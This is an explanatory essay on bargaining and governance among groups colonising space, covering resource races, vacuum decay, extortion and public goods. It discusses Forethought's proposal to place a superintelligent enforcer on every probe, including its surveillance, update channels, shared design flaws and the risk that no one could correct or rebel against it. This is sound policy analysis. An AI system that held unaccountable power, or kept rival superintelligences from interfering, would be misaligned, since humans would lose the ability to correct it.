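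Tomasik thinks it might work better if every galaxy contained a balanced mixture of the factions, so that each could keep the others in check locally. If neighbours could respond to cheating within a year, factions would do better by being honest at any r up to 69%. But one faction might eliminate the others in its galaxy, and distant allies might never learn of it or be able to help. A mixture also gives up much of the appeal of value zones, where each group can live by its own values without sharing power.

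He concludes that a bargain is easiest to make before the first probes leave, while the parties are close enough to inspect each other and respond quickly. They could assign each faction its own region, or have every probe carry the same agreed mixture of projects, which would remove the temptation to colonize more than one's share. Both plans require the colonists' values to stay fixed after departure.

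### Less to quarrel over

Zones that seldom meet also have fewer reasons to fight. Earl and Andy share no border or water supply, and neither has goods passing through the other's territory. If their bargain fails, each keeps his own galaxy but loses the gains from trade, which may have been small anyway.

Tomasik's compromise is worth 60 because the alternative is a fight that either side might lose. If distance makes both zones safe from conquest, they have no such fight to avoid, and their gains have to come from trade alone. In Ord's example, two donors on opposite sides of the American gun control debate each plan to give $1,000 to a campaign. The two campaigns would roughly cancel each other out, so the donors agree to give the $2,000 to a charity they both support. This kind of deal is also possible only between people who are working against each other.

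Most of the trade worth protecting would probably be local, where the honesty condition is much easier to meet. Tomasik points out that the Milky Way alone has 100 to 400 billion stars, so compromise within one galaxy would matter enormously even if galaxies never traded. Civilisations around neighbouring stars would also have more to quarrel over.

Distance does less to resolve disputes about what happens inside a zone. A group that cares about suffering wherever it occurs has as much reason to object to it in Andromeda as at the nearest star. If Andy wants nothing from that group, the group can't apply pressure by withdrawing trade.

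## Harms that later punishment cannot deter

Andy could do great harm without breaking a promise or entering anyone else's territory. He could use up stars that nobody owns yet, trigger a disaster that reaches every zone, fill his own galaxy with suffering, or threaten to do something terrible unless another group pays him. Secure borders would not prevent any of this. Punishment afterwards might come too late, or he might not care about the threat of it.

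### Racing for unclaimed stars

The economist Robin Hanson coined the phrase "burning the cosmic commons" for a race in which colonists use up the resources of space to reach more of them before their rivals do. Speed is an advantage in such a race, but the last increases in speed, near light speed, take a great deal of energy. The table shows how long a probe would take to reach Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, and how much energy it would need compared with a probe at 90% of light speed.

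| Share of light speed | Travel time in years | Relative energy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,778,000 | 1 |
| 99% | 2,525,000 | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 2,502,500 | 17 |
| 99.99% | 2,500,250 | 54 |

The last step more than triples the energy and saves about 2,250 years. That saving would hardly matter to a group that only wanted to use Andromeda, but a group in a race might spend the extra energy because the first to arrive gets the whole galaxy.

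Suppose a galaxy is worth 100 and each group's chance of getting it equals its share of the total spending on the race. Two groups would then spend 25 each, wasting half the galaxy's value, while ten groups would spend 9 each, wasting 90%.

Secure borders make the race worse, because whoever arrives first can keep the galaxy for good. Sanctions cannot bring back the energy or dislodge the winner. The groups could agree beforehand on who gets which galaxy, but a group that broke the agreement and arrived first would be just as hard to remove. Forethought warns that, in the worst case, the race could destroy much of the value of space and favour "locust" value systems, which only acquire and consume.

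The waste may not be so large. A one-tonne probe arriving at 99.99% of light speed would need about 140 tonnes of fuel to brake, even with a perfect rocket. But the Sun gives off enough energy in four weeks to launch a billion such probes with their fuel, if the launches waste none of it. A race would use much more than this only if groups could keep improving their chances with heavier, faster or more numerous probes, and nobody knows whether they could.

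### A disaster that reaches every zone

Jordan Stone has catalogued ways one civilization might destroy all the others within its reach, and Forethought stresses that the science behind them is uncertain. One is false vacuum decay. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a technologically mature civilization could trigger it deliberately.

A bubble of vacuum decay would destroy every particle it reached, regardless of borders. Because it would expand at the speed of light, nobody would see it coming, and nobody in its path would survive to punish the culprits. Some culprits would not fear punishment anyway. They might cause the disaster by accident, in an experiment they thought was safe, or they might want to end all life because they believe existence contains too much suffering.

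The danger grows with the number of parties that could trigger vacuum decay. Suppose vacuum decay is possible and each star system has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ever triggering it. With a billion star systems, the chance that at least one triggers it is 63%, and with ten billion it is over 99.99%. If Binder's estimate of the probability that vacuum decay is possible is right, the overall chances are about 16% and 25%. Dividing space among three zones instead of a billion would help only if each zone could control everyone inside it.

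### Suffering inside a zone's borders

If computers can run minds that suffer, which is uncertain, a group could create vast suffering without new physics. The group would not have to be malicious. In Forethought's 2025 essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals a year. They also note that people could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude. The victims might then have nobody to speak up for them, even inside the zone.

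Secure borders protect the zone that causes the suffering, and an embargo works only if that zone wants to trade. Even a successful embargo could not undo the suffering that had already happened.

Unlike vacuum decay, suffering in one star system does not spread to the next. But if one system in a million went badly wrong, there would be about a thousand such systems in a billion. The 2026 post calls some such failures a "statistical inevitability" across billions of galaxies. That follows only if every system keeps some small risk of going wrong, independently of the others. Institutions that could preserve their values without error might avoid that risk.

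The groups may also disagree about which suffering is a harm. Tomasik's deep ecologists want a zone where they can preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, so a common ban on suffering might forbid this.

### Threats against what another group values

Alice can extort Bob by threatening to mistreat animals, even if she has no interest in animals. Suppose she demands 20 from him. Carrying out the threat would cost her 5 and would be as bad for Bob as losing 50, so he pays if he believes her. But once he has refused, she gains nothing by carrying it out. A one-off threat like this is therefore no more credible than Earl's threat to blow up both zones.

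Alice could make her threat credible by building a machine that carries it out automatically, or by threatening many groups in turn, so that her reputation is worth more to her than 5. The iron-clad contracts that would help honest groups keep their promises could also help Alice bind herself to a threat. Bob's best defence is to commit never to pay, and to tell Alice before she builds her machine. Distance makes this harder, and if both commit before either hears from the other, the machine mistreats the animals and both are worse off.

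Alice does all this inside her own zone, so Bob's borders don't protect him. Other groups could punish her, but they would first have to distinguish extortion from honest trade. Bob's payment is an ordinary moral trade if Alice had always planned to keep the animals in bad conditions, but it is extortion if she planned it only to make him pay. The other groups would therefore need to know what she would otherwise have done, which Ord thinks is very hard to judge over long periods.

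Even rare threats could matter a great deal. Suppose spending resources on causing suffering does 100 times as much harm as spending them well could do good. If groups spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, the harm would outweigh all the good they did with the other 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think it may be worth giving up a lot to prevent threats. They add that groups with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

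It is very unclear how likely this is. According to Forethought, researchers have published little about such threats, partly because learning about them can make them more likely, and Moorhouse and MacAskill have not studied them closely. One reason for hope is that extortion has some of the same problems as trade. If Bob cannot see inside Alice's computers, he cannot tell whether paying her has achieved anything.

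### Goods that everyone wants others to fund

Groups can also lose a great deal by failing to do something good together. A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of himself, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", a stand-in for whatever everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values simulations of himself 1,000 times as much as the same amount of consensium.

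If they act separately, they all simulate themselves, and each gets a value of 1,000. If they all make consensium, each gets 1,000,000, because each also values what the others make. But a person who goes back to simulating himself while the rest make consensium gets 1,000,999, so everyone is tempted to do that, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

A threat by everyone to stop making consensium as soon as one person did would, under the formula for repeated dealings, deter free-riding at a δ of only 0.001, because the temptation would be 999 and the loss about a million. But this threat is very fragile. If each person had a one-in-a-million chance of lapsing in any round, there would be a 63% chance that somebody lapsed that round and ended the whole arrangement. The others cannot punish the free-rider alone by excluding him, because he values consensium wherever it exists.

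Forethought concludes that spreading power widely increases the possible gains, but that a world of millions of independent states with no way to compel contributions to shared goods would probably waste them. Governments have usually solved this problem with taxes. Forethought's researchers had hoped that superintelligence would make voluntary contracts work instead, but they found free-riding hard to prevent. A person might even alter his own mind to stop valuing a shared good, so that he had no reason to pay for it. The researchers are also pessimistic about social pressure, which may not work in communities of more than a few thousand people.

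Dividing space among a few zones could avoid much of this. If the million people lived in three equal zones, each zone could tax its own members. A zone's consensium would then be worth about 333,000 to each of its members, even if the other zones made none. Zones of only a few people would lose more. In a world of ten owners, consensium would be worth only 10 to each, so they would all prefer to simulate themselves.

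People can also cooperate without enforcement. Suppose Andy believes that many other people make decisions in much the same way he does. If he decides to free-ride, he has evidence that they will too, so he cannot expect to benefit from their contributions while making none. This works only for people who treat their own choices as evidence of what others will do.

All these gains depend on what people want. If they spent a fixed share of their wealth on shared goods, as many people roughly do today, coordination would not make them spend more. Their shared goal might also be worthless or cruel.

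### A guardian on every probe

Because sanctions between galaxies arrive too late, Forethought proposes preventing the worst acts locally. It takes the idea from a space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which an international deal delays superintelligence until 2040. The supplement suggests in passing that every probe sent to settle another star could carry a superintelligent AI to stop the colony from seizing other people's resources. Forethought also credits Avi Parrack, who described similar powerful but restrained machines in an online comment.

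Forethought calls this built-in enforcer a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state limited to protecting people and their property and enforcing contracts. The proposal has seven parts.

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries an enforcer. People might have to delay the first departures until they have agreed on its design and rules. Slow probes that cannot copy themselves might not need one.
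2. In the new colony, the enforcer keeps enough power to defeat any challenge. It watches the growth of industry and makes sure that any new superintelligence is either loyal to it or unable to interfere.
3. It enforces a short code, which requires everyone to respect property, not destroy the universe and not create astronomical suffering. To do so, it or a trusted delegate probably has to audit how people use computers and other resources.
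4. It stops any probe from leaving for another star without a copy of the enforcer. It also enforces any limits on wasteful racing.
5. If people in different star systems want to make a binding contract, they can ask their enforcers to monitor it and hold them to it.
6. It might collect taxes to pay for public goods.
7. It accepts updates from legitimate authorities. Voters might add a new prohibition, for example, or scientists might discover a new way to destroy the universe that every enforcer should watch for.

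Contract enforcement would solve both of Earl's problems with Andy. The enforcer in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers and stop him as soon as he cheated, so the bargain would hold no matter how impatient he was. The code does not mention extortion, but under it the worst threats would be empty, because Alice's enforcer would not let her carry them out. She could still threaten smaller cruelties, or acts that only Bob considers terrible.

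The enforcers would have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilizations and the whole future, to be well below one. A billion galaxies with a million settled star systems each would need 10¹⁵ enforcers. To keep the expected number of failures to 0.01, each enforcer could have at most a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of ever failing. Forethought acknowledges nobody can achieve perfect reliability today, but thinks backups, error correction and mathematically verified software may make it possible.

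Updates are another weak point, because they travel no faster than light. If scientists on Earth discovered a new way to trigger vacuum decay, their warning would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and someone there might make the same discovery before it arrived. Forethought expects people to learn most of the relevant physics before they leave the solar system, which would make such surprises rare. The expansion of the universe will eventually put some settlements beyond the reach of any update.

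### What the guardians would cost

Forethought's researchers consider the permanence of the rules a major drawback. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, but people would be able to evade a code that is too narrow and rewrite one that is too easy to change. The researchers are glad that no past government could make its laws permanent, and they want people to settle the final code only after long reflection. They argue that alternatives such as filling space with hedonium, or letting a very wise AI make every important decision in each star system, would fix even more in place.

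A flaw shared by every enforcer could be disastrous, since each would be the strongest power in its system. People could reduce this danger by building enforcers to different designs, but then at least one design is more likely to be flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. With a single design, there is a 1% chance that every system is unprotected. If ten designs each guard a tenth of the systems, it is almost impossible for all ten to fail, but there is a 9.6% chance that at least one does. Using several designs is therefore safer when the harm is suffering, which stays in the system where it starts, but riskier when the harm is vacuum decay, because one unprotected system could destroy the rest.

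The enforcers would also have to watch people closely enough to notice superweapons, secret launches and plots to disable the enforcers themselves. For some people, this surveillance would make the future less valuable, however well the system worked. Forethought hopes that watching large industrial sites would be enough and that people could otherwise govern themselves as they liked. The enforcers could also be less strict about offences such as tax evasion, where a few violators would not matter much.

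Surveillance might also be temporary. Once people had settled every star they could reach, and the expansion of space had separated the galaxies for good, a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to another. The enforcers could then switch themselves off. Forethought thinks most lives might be lived after this point, so only a small fraction of all lives would be under surveillance. But nothing would then stop a group from creating suffering in its own galaxy.

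The researchers would not trust any present government with such power. They say they would probably oppose their own proposal unless engineers could strongly guarantee that the enforcers would enforce only the narrow code. This condition is demanding because engineers might prove that a program follows its instructions exactly and still have given it a poor definition of suffering.

Others object to what the enforcers would protect. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues against making property rights in space permanent, though it does not discuss built-in enforcers. Someone with 1,000 galaxies would have enough energy to live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one, so the poorer person would die much sooner because of how wealth happened to be distributed when powerful AI arrived. People who expect a permanent settlement also have a reason to grab as much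 as they can beforehand, so the competition for space could begin as a race for money on Earth.

The essay suggests banning the sale of shares in space, or allocating only the nearest 1,000 light years at first and each more distant shell later. A reader replied that people could increase their share of the later shells by making copies of themselves. An enforcer could apply either rule as easily as it could protect permanent ownership. But a bad initial division would be much harder to correct, because nobody could rebel against the enforcer.

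### Inspectors from several groups

A less drastic arrangement, close to Tomasik's idea of inspectors from every faction, would let several groups inspect each zone without giving any of them overwhelming force. Suppose three groups with different values each send one inspector, who has a 10% chance of missing a hidden weapon. If the inspectors' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If each also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does is 14%. Requiring two of them to agree would cut false alarms to 0.7% but raise the chance of missing a weapon to 2.8%.

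Inspectors from rival groups would be less likely to share one group's blind spots, and no single group could use the inspections for its own purposes. The inspectors would also resemble the monitors in the successful commons Ostrom studied, who answered to the users.

But inspectors who can only report would be useless against vacuum decay, because nobody outside the system could respond in time. The groups might hold separate keys to dangerous machines, so that no machine would run unless all of them agreed. A host could still build another machine in secret or overpower the inspectors. If the inspectors had enough force to prevent this, they would be an enforcer controlled by several groups. Shared control would be safer than a single enforcer if one group tried to abuse its power, but less safe if the groups quarrelled while someone was preparing a disaster.

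### One sovereign in many places, or a shared constitution

Each enforcer would be a sovereign in Hobbes's sense within its own star system. Identical enforcers would also make the same decisions given the same facts, so people everywhere would in effect live under one ruler. That ruler would be more secure than any king because it would not depend on the obedience of soldiers or judges. Vincent Ostrom objected that nobody can hold Hobbes's sovereign accountable, and his objection would apply even more strongly here.

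The enforcers would leave almost everything to the zones. Each zone could choose its own laws, economy and way of life, and no enforcer would take orders from another. The enforcers could hardly form an empire, because messages between them would take too long. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months, while a message to even the nearest star takes more than four years. The enforcers would mainly share a set of rules that people had agreed on beforehand, much like the constitution that stood above even the American cities Ostrom admired.

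In matters of force, the enforcers look much more like sovereigns. Ostrom relied on officials with independent powers to check each other. Enforcers in different galaxies would be too far apart to do this, and identical ones would share the same mistakes, so only their design would restrain them. Zones under them would be polycentric in everything except what the code forbids.

The groups could move closer to Ostrom's model by putting enforcers of different designs in the same star system and letting each block the others. They could also require most zones to consent to any change in the code. But the enforcers might also block each other from acting in an emergency, and a vote among distant galaxies would take millions of years.

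The proposal also needs some authority in the solar system before the first enforcer leaves, because a single probe without an enforcer could defeat the plan. If such a probe travelled at 90% of light speed and had a year's head start, it could reach any star within about 10 light years before a pursuer at 99% caught it. While the groups still lived only hours apart by radio, they might be able to police launches without a ruler by inspecting each other's probes. But they would have to prevent forbidden launches, since punishing the group that sent a probe would not bring it back.
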